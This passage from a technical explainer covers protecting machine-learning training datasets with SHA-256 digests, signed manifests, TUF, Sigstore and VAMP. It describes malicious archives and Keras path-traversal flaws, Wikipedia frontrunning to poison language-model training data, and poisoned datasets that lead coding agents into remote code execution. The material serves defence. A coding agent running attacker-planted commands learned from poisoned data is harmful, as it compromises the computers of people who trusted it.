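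### Files that attack the computer

An attacker who can't predict how the client will train a model can attack the client's computer instead. That harm doesn't depend on the training and can happen as soon as somebody opens the file.

Files in some data formats can run code when a program loads them. The best-known of these formats is pickle, which Python programs use to save objects to disk. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and those instructions can call functions on the computer, including ones that start other programs. Python's documentation therefore tells users to load pickle files only from sources they trust. The Python version of CIFAR-10 consists of pickle files, which is a good reason for torchvision to compare them with its stored digests before loading them. JPEG images and CSV tables contain no such instructions, so an attacker would need to find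 a flaw in the program that reads them to run code.

An archive can do damage even earlier, during extraction. It stores a path for each file, and a program that doesn't check these paths can write files outside the dataset's folder. Security engineers call this path traversal. An archive can also contain symbolic links, which are entries that point to other places on the disk, and a program that follows one may also write outside the folder.

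Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, has a function called get_file that downloads a file and can also extract it. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-12060 Detail*, a malicious tar archive could use symbolic links to make get_file write files anywhere on the disk. Python has an optional filter meant to prevent this, but Keras didn't switch it on. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as high severity in *CVE-2025-12060* (2025) and gives its publication date as 30 October 2025.

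Fixing the Keras flaw took more than one attempt. Python's own extraction code had a related flaw, but according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-12060*, updating Python was not enough and users also needed Keras 3.12. Keras had its own filter, but it checked paths before extraction, and according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-12638*, an error with very long paths during extraction still allowed files to be written outside the destination folder. Version 3.12.0 had another gap. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-12482*, Keras did not check symbolic links as strictly as ordinary files, which was most serious on Python 3.10 and 3.11, where its filter was the only protection.

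In the running example, a malicious images-2.tar could contain all 30,000 photographs plus one extra file that extracts outside the shared folder. If that file replaced a script that the student runs every morning, the attacker's code would run with the student's permissions. It could read the group's other work or change datasets that the student had downloaded safely. Checking the archive's digest before extracting it would stop this attack, even with a vulnerable version of Keras.

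Poisoned data can also reach a computer through the model that learns from it, as in the experiments by Hu and colleagues. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can trigger remote code execution. The Microsoft researchers focused on coding agents, which write software and often have permission to run commands. The computer at risk may belong to someone who never downloaded the dataset. A malware scan on the student's machine might well find nothing, because the training files don't have to run any code.

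## What a matching SHA-256 digest proves and what it does not

The publisher applies the hash function *H* to a file *x* to get the expected digest *h* = *H*(*x*). The client receives a file *x′*, which may differ from *x*, and accepts it only if *H*(*x′*) = *h*.

A mismatch proves that the files differ, whether because of an attack or a damaged disk. A match is slightly weaker evidence. Because there are far more possible files than the 2^256 possible digests, many files share each digest. The client can treat a match as proof that *x′* is *x* only because nobody knows a practical way to find another file with the same digest. The client also needs the right *h*, and we assume for now that it came from somewhere the attacker can't alter.

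### How SHA-256 processes a file

SHA-256 reads a file in 512-bit (64-byte) blocks and carries a 256-bit running value, called the chaining value, from each block to the next. *SHA-256/224*, a reference page at Graz University of Technology, lists these sizes and a maximum file length of just under 2^64 bits. That is about two million terabytes, far larger than any dataset.

The calculation first pads the end of the file with a single 1 bit, some zeros and the file's length, so that the total fills a whole number of blocks. The chaining value starts as a constant that the standard specifies. A compression function then mixes each block into the chaining value in 64 steps, using additions, rotations of bits and simple logical operations. If the padded file has *n* blocks, *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, then

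*v*ᵢ = *f*(*v*ᵢ₋₁, *b*ᵢ) and *H*(*x*) = *v*ₙ

where *f* is the compression function and *v*₀ is the constant. A 40 GB archive goes through *f* about 625 million times, and the last chaining value is the digest.

A change in one block alters the chaining value at that point, which alters the next one, and so on to the end of the file. Here are the digests of two five-letter texts:

| Text | SHA-256 digest |
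|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824 |
| Hello | 185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969 |

In ASCII, "h" and "H" differ by one bit, but the two digests differ in 125 of their 256 bits, about as many as two random values would. An attacker therefore can't match a digest by gradually adjusting a file, because the digest of an almost identical file is no closer to the target than that of an unrelated one.

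### Preimages, second preimages and collisions

Cryptographers ask how hard it is to do three different things to a hash function.

| Property | What the attacker starts with | What must be infeasible to find | Generic cost for SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preimage resistance | A digest | Any file with that digest | About 2^256 |
| Second-preimage resistance | A file | A different file with the same digest | About 2^256 |
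| Collision resistance | Nothing in particular | Any two different files with the same digest | About 2^128 |

A generic attack computes digests by trial and error and works against any function with a 256-bit output. Each file the attacker tries has one chance in 2^256 of matching a given digest. Finding a collision, meaning any two files with the same digest, takes far fewer attempts because each file may match any other file tried. There are *q*(*q* − 1)/2 pairs among *q* files, so a match becomes likely after about 2^128 files.

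Even 2^128 hashes are too many to compute in practice. In late 2025, all the machines in the Bitcoin network together computed roughly 10^21 hashes a second. At that rate, 2^128 hashes would take about 11 billion years.

Finding a second preimage takes less work for long files. Hashing a long file produces many chaining values, and an attacker can try to match any of them and then reuse the rest of the honest file. The file length in the padding was supposed to block this shortcut, but the cryptographers John Kelsey and Bruce Schneier published a way around it in 2005. For a file of 2^*k* blocks, their attack takes roughly 2^(256 − *k*) operations. The 40 GB archive has about 2^29 blocks, so a second preimage would take around 2^227 operations, and even a file of the maximum length would require about 2^201. The attack makes no practical difference for SHA-256, but it matters more for functions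 with shorter digests.

### Why the attacker on the route needs a second preimage

Suppose the institute in the running example had published a SHA-256 digest for images-2.tar, and the doctoral student had a genuine copy of the digest. The institute finished the archive and computed the digest before the attacker took over the department's router. The attacker can download the archive and read the digest, but can't change either at the institute.

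The attacker can send the student any file, but the student's script will accept it only if its digest equals that of the original archive, images-2.tar. To get poisoned photographs past the check, the attacker therefore has to find a second preimage, which is a different file with the same digest.

An attacker could use a method for finding preimages to produce a file that matches the published digest and is almost certainly different from the original. A method for finding collisions would not be enough, because it produces two files whose digests match each other but not the digest of images-2.tar, so the student's script would reject both. Attacks of both kinds appear in the research literature, and news reports often describe either kind as "breaking" a hash function, so it helps to check which kind a report is about.

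To poison the dataset, the attacker needs a second preimage that is also a working archive containing the photographs needed for the attack, which can only make the search harder. A second preimage of random bytes would pass the check but fail to unpack.

### When a collision is enough

This argument assumes the attacker had no influence over the honest file. It can fail for the many datasets that accept contributions from the public.

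Suppose the institute collects its street photographs from volunteers and publishes a list of their digests. A malicious volunteer prepares two versions of a photograph, one harmless and one poisoned, that have the same digest. The volunteer submits the harmless version, and the institute inspects it, finds nothing wrong, and computes its digest. Later the volunteer, or a partner who controls a router or mirror, sends clients the poisoned version, which passes the check. This attack requires only a collision, because the volunteer controlled both files before the institute hashed either.

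The same trick can work on a whole archive. If two versions of a photograph lead to the same chaining value and everything after them is identical, the final digests are identical too. This is harder because the volunteer has to predict the part of the archive that comes before the photograph, and the attack fails if the institute resizes or re-encodes the photograph.

If the hash function resists collisions, a published digest commits the publisher to a single version of the file. Without collision resistance, a dishonest publisher could build two archives with the same digest, give the clean one to reviewers and send the poisoned one to a chosen client.

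An ordinary computer can produce two files with the same MD5 digest in seconds if the files begin with the same content. Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger also developed chosen-prefix collisions, in which the attacker chooses a different beginning for each file, then adds calculated data to each so that the digests match. This makes it much easier to prepare two files with different meanings.

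SHA-1, which has a 160-bit digest, lasted longer. Researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI published the first collision in 2017, and a chosen-prefix collision followed in 2020, at a computing cost of tens of thousands of dollars. SHA-1 still matters for datasets because most Git repositories use it to identify their contents. Git LFS puts a large file's SHA-256 digest in a pointer file, but Git identifies the pointer file by SHA-1.

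Git software reduces this risk by checking for signs of known collision attacks while it computes the hash, but this slows hashing considerably. Reis (2026), in *Solving for faster SHA-1 collision detection*, measured an existing library at 28–29% of the speed of plain SHA-1 and wrote a replacement that runs at 68–81%. Detection is a reasonable stopgap for old repositories, but it catches only known attacks. There is no reason to rely on it for a new dataset when SHA-256 is available.

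### Whether poisoned data can match an existing MD5 digest

Many datasets, including CIFAR-10, still come with an MD5 digest but no stronger one, so it matters in practice whether MD5 protects a download. The literature on poisoning includes a pessimistic answer.

Zahálka (2023), in *Trainwreck*, describes an attack that damages a model by making almost invisible changes to its training images. Each image moves slightly towards the most similar other class. No pixel changes by more than 8/255 of its range, and the number of images in each class stays the same. When Zahálka altered every training image in CIFAR-10, the accuracy of one network trained from scratch fell from 89.6% to 11.5%, barely above the 10% that guessing would give. (A large pretrained network, with only its last layer retrained, lost less than two percentage points.)

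A person scrolling through those images would probably not notice the change, and counting them would not reveal it either. Comparing digests would reveal it immediately, and Zahálka recommends checking the data against SHA-256 or SHA-512 digests of a clean copy. For MD5, however, Zahálka warns that "it may be easy to alter poisoned data" by adding content at the beginning or end until the digest matches the original's.

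The warning cites Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger's work on chosen-prefix collisions, but that work doesn't support it. Their method makes two files collide by adding calculated data to both. An attacker replacing the existing CIFAR-10 archive can add data only to the poisoned one, because the original archive and its digest were finished long ago. The attacker therefore needs a second preimage, which is much harder to find than a collision, even for MD5.

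The known attacks are very difficult to carry out. In 2009 Yu Sasaki and Kazumaro Aoki published a preimage attack on the full MD5 function with a complexity of about 2^123.4, slightly below the generic 2^128. *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved on the earlier preimage attacks, but nobody has publicly produced a second preimage for MD5.

For a big archive, the shortcut for long files works better than the 2009 attack. CIFAR-10's archive has about 2.7 million blocks, or 2^21.3, which reduces the work of finding a second preimage to about 2^107 operations. That would take around 5,000 years at 10^21 operations a second. The 19 GB archive of COCO's training images has about 2^28 blocks, so the attack would need about 2^100 operations, or roughly 40 years at the same rate. No known attacker has that much computing power to spend on tampering with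 an image dataset, but the margin is uncomfortably small for data that people may use for decades.

The next table compares the functions for an archive the size of CIFAR-10's. The second-preimage figures use the shortcut for long files.

| Function | Digest length | Cheapest known collision | Second preimage for a 170 MB archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 128 bits | Seconds on an ordinary computer | About 2^107 |
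| SHA-1 | 160 bits | About 2^61 | About 2^139 |
| SHA-256 | 256 bits | About 2^128 | About 2^235 |

As far as is publicly known, checking CIFAR-10 against a genuine MD5 digest protects a client from an attacker on the route, so the warning in *Trainwreck* is wrong about that case. Its advice to use SHA-256 is still right, because a client usually can't tell whether an attacker contributed to a dataset before the publisher hashed it, and SHA-256 protects the download either way with little extra work. Publishers who list only an MD5 digest should add a SHA-256 one. Until they do, checking the MD5 digest is better than checking nothing.

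### Attacks on SHA-256 as of December 2026

No public attack on full SHA-256 does better than the generic methods. Researchers measure progress by attacking versions with fewer than the full 64 steps. In 2008, according to *SHA-256/224*, the best collision attacks reached 24 steps. Mendel and colleagues published a theoretical 31-step attack in 2013. *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody got further for more than a decade. *Practical Collision on SHA-512* (Li, 2025) records that researchers produced an actual 31-step collision in 2024.

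Progress was much faster in 2026. Zhang and colleagues reached 37 steps. Separately, *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made collisions practical for 35 steps and gave theoretical attacks for 36 and 37. Within days, Li and Liu had posted *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (2026) with different co-authors. It reduced the complexity of a 36-step attack to 2^58.1, which is within reach of a well-equipped group, and attacked 38 steps with a complexity of 2^104.3. The 39 steps in the title refer to the related function SHA-512, and the method doesn't produce an effective attack on 39-step SHA-256.

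Collision attacks on SHA-256 gained seven steps in about a year, after gaining none in the previous decade, but 26 steps remain. The computation required rises steeply as attacks cover more steps, and going from 36 to 38 multiplied it by about 2^46. Collision attacks also wouldn't help someone who has to match an honest file's digest.

Results on preimages are more relevant to a tampered download. Guo and colleagues extended the preimage attack record from 45 steps to 47, the first improvement in a decade. Preimage attacks cover more steps than collision attacks, even though preimages are harder to find, because researchers count any attack that beats the generic method as a success. For preimages, the generic method takes about 2^256 operations, so an attack can count and still require far too much computation to be practical.

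AI makes forecasts in this area less certain. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that tests of unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reports that neither the companies nor the US government has named the affected algorithms. Mozilla understands that the discovery concerns at least one widely used public-key system, the kind of cryptography behind certificates and digital signatures.

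Nothing made public so far suggests that the findings affect SHA-256. The companies say their findings don't affect NIST's new post-quantum standards. One of those standards, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, has versions that rely on SHA-256 to resist attacks much like second-preimage attacks. If the models had found a serious weakness of that kind, it would be hard to reconcile with the companies' statement. This evidence is indirect, and the details could still show otherwise. For now, the announcement matters more for how a client obtains a digest, since certificates and signatures often protect that step.

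Aumasson (2026) argues in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that AI will struggle to break symmetric cryptography, which includes hash functions and ordinary ciphers. Aumasson, a cryptographer who helped design the BLAKE hash functions, thinks a clever insight can exploit the tidy mathematical structures behind public-key systems, whereas designers of hash functions deliberately remove structure. BLAKE3, for example, is a long sequence of simple operations that interfere with one another. Most attacks on such designs trace how a small difference in the input spreads, and researchers have already explored that approach heavily.

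Aumasson cites Anthropic's July 2026 result on the cipher AES-128 as an example. A Claude model improved an attack on seven of the ten rounds but found nothing against the full version. Aumasson wrote before the December announcement, but a weakness in a public-key system would fit his argument well. The jump from 31 to 38 steps fits it less well, because better search tools allowed considerable progress in an area that had seemed exhausted. That progress is a reason to follow the research, but it gives publishers no reason to avoid SHA-256 today.

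### File sizes, checksums and ETags

Download tools often make other checks that look similar to a digest comparison. Most of these detect only accidental errors, and an attacker can easily get past them.

The simplest is file size, which the attacker in the running example could match by adding filler.

A checksum is a short number that depends on every byte of a file. In *Colliding the sum checksum*, McPherrin (2019) recalls having to hand in checksums of a homework program on paper, so that the teacher could later confirm that the code hadn't changed after the deadline. The course used an old command called sum, which adds up the bytes of a file and rotates the total after each one. The result is a 16-bit number with only 65,536 possible values, so a student could find a match by guessing. Every step is also reversible, which let McPherrin write a program that calculates what to add to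 a file to produce any chosen checksum.

A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) is a better checksum that has the same weakness against an attacker. Engineers designed it to catch noise on communication lines, and formats such as ZIP, gzip and PNG contain a 32-bit version. A CRC follows simple algebraic rules, so anyone who alters a file can work out four bytes that restore the old value. Usually the attacker doesn't need to do this, because the archive carries its own CRC values and repacking it with poisoned photographs automatically creates new, correct ones. An archive that unpacks without a CRC error has not been damaged since it was packed, but the attacker may have packed it.

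An ETag is a label that a web server attaches to a file so that clients can tell whether their saved copy is out of date. The HTTP standard allows any text as the label, such as a version number or a date. Some servers use a digest. Amazon's storage service, for example, often uses the MD5 digest for a file uploaded in one piece, but a different kind of value for a file uploaded in parts. A client that treats every ETag as an MD5 digest will raise false alarms. Even when the ETag is a digest, it arrives in the same reply as the file, so an attacker who can alter traffic on an unencrypted connection can replace both.

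A perceptual hash, which gives similar pictures similar values, isn't a substitute for a SHA-256 digest. Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to change a picture without changing its perceptual hash.

### Data that was already poisoned

The publisher computes a digest from the bytes it has at the time. If those bytes were already poisoned, every client will receive poisoned data that still passes the check.

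Wikipedia shows how this can happen even when the publisher is honest. Many language models are trained on it, and it supplied over 75% of the training words for BERT, an influential early model. Anyone can edit an article, but other editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time will rarely end up in a training set.

Developers, though, use snapshots of the whole of Wikipedia rather than the live articles. Carlini and colleagues realised that an attacker could time an edit to land just before a snapshot, which they call frontrunning. English Wikipedia starts a snapshot on the 1st and the 20th of each month. Several programs work through the articles in a fixed order, at a pace that barely changes between snapshots, and the whole job takes nearly a day. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, publishes live progress figures. An attacker can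 use these and the timing of the previous snapshot to predict when the programs will reach a particular article. Even if an editor undoes the change a few minutes later, it stays in the snapshot permanently.

Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in this way. That share is much larger than the amounts that were enough to plant backdoors in experiments on language models, but the attacker would have to make a huge number of edits without editors or automatic filters noticing the pattern.

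A SHA-256 digest of the finished snapshot would not detect malicious edits that were in the articles when the snapshot was made. Two laboratories could download it from different mirrors, get digests that match the official one, and train on the same malicious sentences. The defence has to come before the publisher computes the digest. Carlini and colleagues suggest visiting the articles in random order, or holding edits back long enough for trusted moderators to undo the bad ones.

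A file can match its published digest even if the publisher poisoned it or made honest mistakes in it. If the institute's annotators confused buses with trams, a perfect copy of labels.csv contains all their errors. If the institute photographed only sunny streets, a model trained on a verified copy may still perform poorly in the rain. A client has to check for these problems by examining the data and finding out how the publisher collected it.

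Files can also change after the check. The attack in *Trainwreck* assumes an intruder who breaks into the victim's computers, copies the training data, alters it elsewhere and puts it back. In the running example, a digest comparison on the first day can't detect changes that a colleague's faulty script or an intruder made to the shared folder in the second year. The comparison also covered only the archives, but the training program reads the photographs extracted from them.

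### Digests as a record of training data

A digest identifies the data a model learned from, which is valuable even if that data turns out to be poisoned.

If the institute discovers a year after publication that images-2.tar contained malicious photographs from the start, it can announce the digest of the bad version. Every group that recorded the digests of its training files can then tell whether its models are affected, even if it has since deleted the archive. A group without that record would know only that it had downloaded a file called images-2.tar at about that time.

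The record also helps investigators trace the cause of a faulty model. If the group's saved digest matches the institute's, nobody replaced the file in transit, and investigators should look at the institute's data or at what happened after the download. If the digests differ, the group received something the institute never released. Even a laboratory that was the only victim could compare its digest with everyone else's.

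*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) proposes a way for a developer to prove, after training, which data and procedure produced a model. The developer records the digest of every training example, the network's design, its initial weights (the adjustable numbers that training changes) and the order in which training used the examples.

The developer builds a hash tree from these records by hashing each one, joining the digests in pairs and hashing each pair, and repeating this until a single digest, the root, remains. The developer then signs the root. With 90,000 photographs, proving that one record belongs to the set takes only about 17 other digests, because each level of the tree has half as many digests as the level below it.

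An outsider can check a model completely by verifying the signature, confirming that the data and records match the root, and repeating the training. If this produces the same model, the developer told the truth about how it was made. This assumes that training gives exactly the same result each time, which takes some care because many programs that train on graphics processors produce slightly different numbers on each run.

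Repeating the whole training run is also expensive. Berghoff therefore describes a cheaper version, where the developer saves the model at intervals and the outsider repeats only a random selection of the segments between them. If there are *m* segments, the developer has falsified *a* of them, and the outsider repeats *v*, the chance that the outsider misses every false one is roughly

*p* ≈ exp(−*a* × *v*/*m*)

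as long as *v* is small compared with *m*. With 2,500 segments, five of them false and 50 repeated, *p* is about 0.90, so the developer would probably get away with it. To have a 95% chance of catching the same developer, the outsider would have to repeat about 45% of the segments. Berghoff adds that a developer could lie about how many training steps a segment contains and hide a large amount of poisoned training in one of them. Spot checks of this kind might deter a developer who has a reputation to lose, but they are weak evidence about any particular model.

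Berghoff states that even the complete check shows only that the developer used the stated data, not that the data is free of poison. Somebody still has to examine the data with other methods, which Berghoff considered unreliable against sophisticated attacks.

The same kind of record could start earlier, when a sensor or camera first produces the data, and cover each step up to the finished training set. Berghoff argues that this could prevent anyone from adding poisoned examples along the way. Such a record would suit the institute's street photographs if the institute took them itself, but it would not have helped with Wikipedia, where the malicious edit is already in the article when the snapshot program first reads it.

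## Where the expected digest must come from

A SHA-256 check protects a download only if the attacker can't replace the expected digest along with the file. An attacker who can replace both sends an altered file *x′* instead of *x*, and sends *h′* = *H*(*x′*) as the expected digest. The client then tests whether *H*(*x′*) = *h′*, which is true for any file the attacker chooses, so the attacker doesn't need to break any cryptography.

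Suppose the institute in the running example lists the digests of its four files in a text file called SHA256SUMS, and the mirror copies it along with the archives. The doctoral student adds a check to the download script, but the script fetches SHA256SUMS from the mirror over plain HTTP, just like the archives.

The attacker on the department's router has prepared an altered images-2.tar. The attacker computes its digest in one pass through the file and substitutes it for the original digest in SHA256SUMS. The router replaces both files on their way to the student. The script hashes the altered archive, finds the same 64 characters in the list, and reports a match.

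The check may even do harm, because colleagues who later question the data will find a log of a successful verification. But if the log also contains the digest, anyone who compares it with the institute's own list will discover the attack.

SHA256SUMS is only about 300 bytes, so the institute can easily fix this by serving it over HTTPS from its own website, as it already does with labels.csv, and leaving the archives on the mirror. The attacker can then replace an archive but not its digest, unless they exploit one of the gaps in HTTPS.

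### The Linux Mint compromise

HTTPS doesn't help if the attacker controls the website that displays the digest. On 20 February 2016, attackers broke into the website of Linux Mint, a free operating system, through its WordPress software. They changed the site's download links to point to an installation image they had built with a backdoor, which gave them hidden access to computers running it. Hundreds of users downloaded it that day, according to CNCF's *Hacked Linux Mint*. According to Corbet's *Trouble at Linux Mint* (2016), the project then put the site back online without fully securing it, and the attackers restored their link the next day.

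gHacks' *Linux Mint hacked, ISO images compromised* (2016) reports that the attackers also changed the digest on the site to match their image. The project's announcement doesn't mention this. However, its leader, Clement Lefebvre, wrote in the comments that the team learned of the attack quickly because people found contradictory MD5 digests, which they could do because the digests were in many places. One user in New Zealand downloaded two copies, found the same wrong digest for both, and didn't install either. Another had skipped the check and spent a couple of hours trying to install the altered system.

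Several readers asked why the site didn't use HTTPS. Lefebvre agreed that it should, but pointed out that the hacked server would have sent the same false information over an encrypted connection.

Lee, in *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums*, points out that someone who can change a download link can also change the digest next to it, whether that digest is MD5 or SHA-256. Lee also writes that it would not be difficult to build a malicious image with the genuine image's MD5 digest. That claim, like the warning in *Trainwreck*, is wrong because it would take a second preimage, not a collision.

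### Six sources of a digest

The table compares the places where a client might get an expected digest.

| Source | Whom the client must trust | Attack that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The download page | Whoever controls the website | Changing the digest and the file together |
| A separate site or a paper | Whoever controls the second source | Changing both sources, or directing the client to a false one |
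| A library's source code | The library's maintainers and distributors | Tampering with the library, or with the file from which the maintainers took the digest |
| A record of the first download | Everyone on the route that day | Replacing the first download |
| A signed manifest | Whoever holds the signing key | Stealing the key, or sending an old manifest |
| A public append-only log | The publisher, and whoever monitors the log | Adding a false entry that nobody notices |

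A digest on the download page is still useful when the archive comes from somewhere else, such as a mirror. It offers little protection when the page and the archive are on the same server.

A second source can be another university's website or the paper that introduced the dataset. Many libraries and readers keep copies of a paper, so an attacker can't change it unnoticed. But the digest in the paper won't match if the dataset is later corrected, and someone who finds the paper through a link on a hacked page may be reading a fake.

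Two sites that list the same digest aren't necessarily independent, because one may have copied it from the other. Even a copied digest can reveal a later change to the original. Shanghai Jiao Tong University lists the same MD5 digest for CIFAR-10 as the Toronto page, so if someone hacked only the Toronto server and changed the digest there, the two would no longer match.

Pinning a digest in a library's source code, as torchvision does for CIFAR-10, fixes the value before the download starts. An attacker on the route can't alter it unless they also tampered with the installation of the library. Anyone who could do that could run their own code on the client's machine and would have little need for a poisoned dataset. Relying on a pinned digest therefore requires little extra trust from a client who already uses the library, as long as the maintainers had the genuine file when they recorded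 the digest. If they computed it from an altered download, the library would accept the altered file and reject the real one.

### Trust on first use

If the publisher provides no digest, a client can record the digest of the first copy it downloads and compare every later copy with it. Security engineers call this trust on first use. SSH, a common program for logging in to remote computers, does something similar. It usually asks the user to accept a server's key on the first connection and warns if the key later changes.

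This method detects changes after the first download, but it gives no protection if the attacker has already replaced that copy. If the student recorded the digest of the altered images-2.tar, a genuine copy from the institute would fail the check, and the student might conclude that the genuine copy was fake.

The client can make the first digest more trustworthy by downloading the file again over an unrelated network, or by asking another laboratory for its digest. The attacker on the department's router can't alter a download that a colleague makes at home. The Turkish provider's equipment served its spyware only to certain connections, and DKnife could wait before it attacked the same victim again, so a second download might well have had a different digest in both cases. A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because every client may receive the same altered file if someone has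 hacked the mirror.

### From a trusted channel to a trusted key

With a digital signature, the client no longer has to trust the channel that delivers the digest. The institute puts its four digests in a manifest and signs the manifest with its private key. The client can then download both the manifest and the signature over plain HTTP from any mirror. An attacker can change a digest in the manifest, but can't produce a valid signature for the changed version without the private key.

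The client still needs to get the institute's public key from a source the attacker doesn't control, but this is easier than getting every digest that way. Each version of each file needs a new digest, whereas one key can cover everything the institute publishes for years. The client can also get the key well before an attack begins.

Linux Mint had a signed list of SHA-256 digests in 2016. CNCF records that the attackers compromised the publishing infrastructure but not the developers' keys, so checking an image against the signed list would have exposed the tampering. Lee found the list and its signature on a mirror, but the download page didn't mention them. Lee could say only that one key "appears to be" the right one, and the software showed the key owner's identity as unknown. Updates through the system's package manager were safe because it checks their signatures automatically.

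A reader of the project's announcement pointed out that if the project put a link to its public key on the website, an attacker could replace the link too. The reader suggested that community members sign the project's key with their own keys, so that a fake key would lack their signatures. That works for people who already have a trusted key from one of those members, which probably excludes most newcomers.

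A signature also leaves some attacks open. Someone who steals the private key can sign a poisoned manifest that looks genuine. A weakness in the signature algorithm could let an attacker forge manifests from any publisher who uses it.

The other two attacks use genuine signatures. Suppose the institute discovers that the original images-2.tar contains malicious photographs from a volunteer, and releases a corrected version 2. In a rollback attack, the attacker sends clients version 1 with its old manifest, whose signature is still valid. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps answering update requests with the last manifest the client received, so the client never detects that version 2 exists.

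### How The Update Framework limits these attacks

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for distributing software updates safely even if an attacker steals some of the publisher's keys. It divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys and its own signed file:

- The *root* file lists the keys for every role and how many of them must sign.
- The *targets* file is the manifest, with the length and digest of each file.
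- The *snapshot* file gives the current version number of the targets file.
- The *timestamp* file identifies the current snapshot and expires soon, perhaps after a day.

The client starts with a trusted copy of the root file, which usually comes with its software. It first checks for a newer root, then fetches the timestamp, snapshot and targets files in that order. For each one, it checks the signatures and the expiry date, and rejects any version number lower than the one it saved last time. It downloads the archive only after these checks pass, then compares the archive's digest with the one in the targets file.

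The version numbers prevent a rollback for a client that has already seen version 2. The expiry date limits how long a freeze can last, because the attacker can replay an old timestamp file only until it expires. A new client has no saved version numbers, so it depends on the expiry dates, which work only if the client's clock is right.

A server has to sign timestamps regularly, so it must keep the timestamp key online, where it is easiest to steal. Someone who steals only that key can prolong a freeze but can't approve a poisoned archive. The publisher can keep the root and targets keys offline and require several signatures. If five people each hold a targets key and three must sign, a thief needs at least three keys. The chance of getting them is about 0.12% if each key independently has a 5% chance of theft, but higher if all five people keep their keys in the same office. After a theft,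 the publisher can replace the keys by issuing a new root file, which must be signed by enough holders of both the old and the new root keys.

TUF suits software that changes every week better than a dataset that changes every few years. The institute would have to keep a signing service running for as long as anyone wanted the photographs. If the service stopped when a grant ended, clients would reject an intact dataset because its timestamp had expired. A small publisher may do better with a signed, versioned manifest and a page listing withdrawn versions. Researchers repeating an old experiment need the old version anyway, so they should pin it and check whether the publisher has withdrawn it.

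### Public logs

A public append-only log makes it harder to deceive a single laboratory without anyone else noticing. The publisher adds each manifest to the log, and clients accept only manifests that are in it. An attacker who steals the publisher's key must then add the poisoned manifest to the log, where the publisher can find it.

Such a log usually arranges its entries in a hash tree, like the one Berghoff proposed for training records, so the operator can prove that the log contains a particular entry. A second proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order, so the operator can't delete one unnoticed. A dishonest operator could still show one tree to the student and another to everyone else. To detect this, clients or independent observers have to compare the root hashes they receive.

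For URL-list datasets, Carlini and colleagues propose a public log, similar to the certificate logs that browsers use, that records every address, its caption and the digest of its content. Their simpler defence, a list of digests from the dataset's maintainer, relies on the maintainer being honest and giving everyone the same list. A public log could reveal when a compromised maintainer gives different clients different lists, and could help people find wrong captions and expired addresses. Carlini and colleagues also suggest logging the download tools.

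A log doesn't stop a client from accepting a false entry before anyone notices it. The institute has to monitor the log for manifests that it didn't sign, and a small research group may never do so.

### Sigstore and OpenSSF Model Signing

Many publishers don't sign anything because they would have to protect a private key for years. Sigstore, a free service for signing software, lets them log in with an existing account, such as an email account, instead of keeping a long-lived key. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the account to a new key. The publisher signs the file with that key, a public log records the signature, and the publisher can delete the key.

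The client checks the signature, the account named in the certificate, and the log's evidence that the signing happened during the ten minutes the certificate was valid. A stolen key is almost useless once the certificate expires, but someone who takes over the institute's account can still sign as the institute. The client must also know which account to expect, since anyone can get a valid Sigstore signature for their own account. Clients get Sigstore's root keys through The Update Framework (TUF).

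OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation, signs machine-learning models, which often consist of many large files. The software hashes every file in a folder, lists the digests in a manifest and signs the manifest with Sigstore or an ordinary key. The client hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

The same procedure would work for a folder of photographs, but it is unclear whether any major publisher used TUF, Sigstore or OpenSSF Model Signing for datasets in 2026. Even if the publishers of CIFAR-10 and COCO began signing them, users of the existing download code would not benefit until its maintainers added a signature check.

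### VAMP

Stokes and colleagues designed VAMP specifically for training data and built it as a web service on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It extends an earlier system for showing where news pictures and videos came from. The creator of a dataset writes and then signs a manifest containing SHA-256 or SHA-512 digests of the data and labels. The manifest can be part of the dataset file or a separate file, such as training.csv.man for training.csv.

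A ledger service records a dataset's manifest or its digest in a public ledger and returns a receipt, which a client can check without contacting the ledger. The ledger also preserves the order of publishers' releases, whereas the date on an ordinary signature may come from a clock that an attacker has set.

VAMP uses the same kind of manifest for training software and finished models, and a manifest can point back to earlier ones. In the running example, a manifest for the folder of extracted photographs could point to the one for images-2.tar, and the classifier's manifest could point to both the data and the training code. If the institute later withdrew the archive, a user of the classifier could follow these links and find out that the classifier was affected.

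For large files, the manifest can list a digest for each section. A training program could then check every batch as it reads it, which would catch changes made on the disk after the download. However, developers often choose the batch size by experiment, so the manifest would need separate digests for every size they might try.

Stokes and colleagues assume that the service, the ledger and the certificate authorities are all secure. The DigiNotar break-in shows that this is a strong assumption, especially since any standard authority can issue the certificates. They also argue that it is easier to identify the signer of a dataset than the signer of a news video, because there are far fewer datasets. That seems reasonable for CIFAR-10 but less so for a hub where anyone can upload data. They report no tests on a machine-learning dataset, and the performance figures they cite come from video.

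### Government guidance

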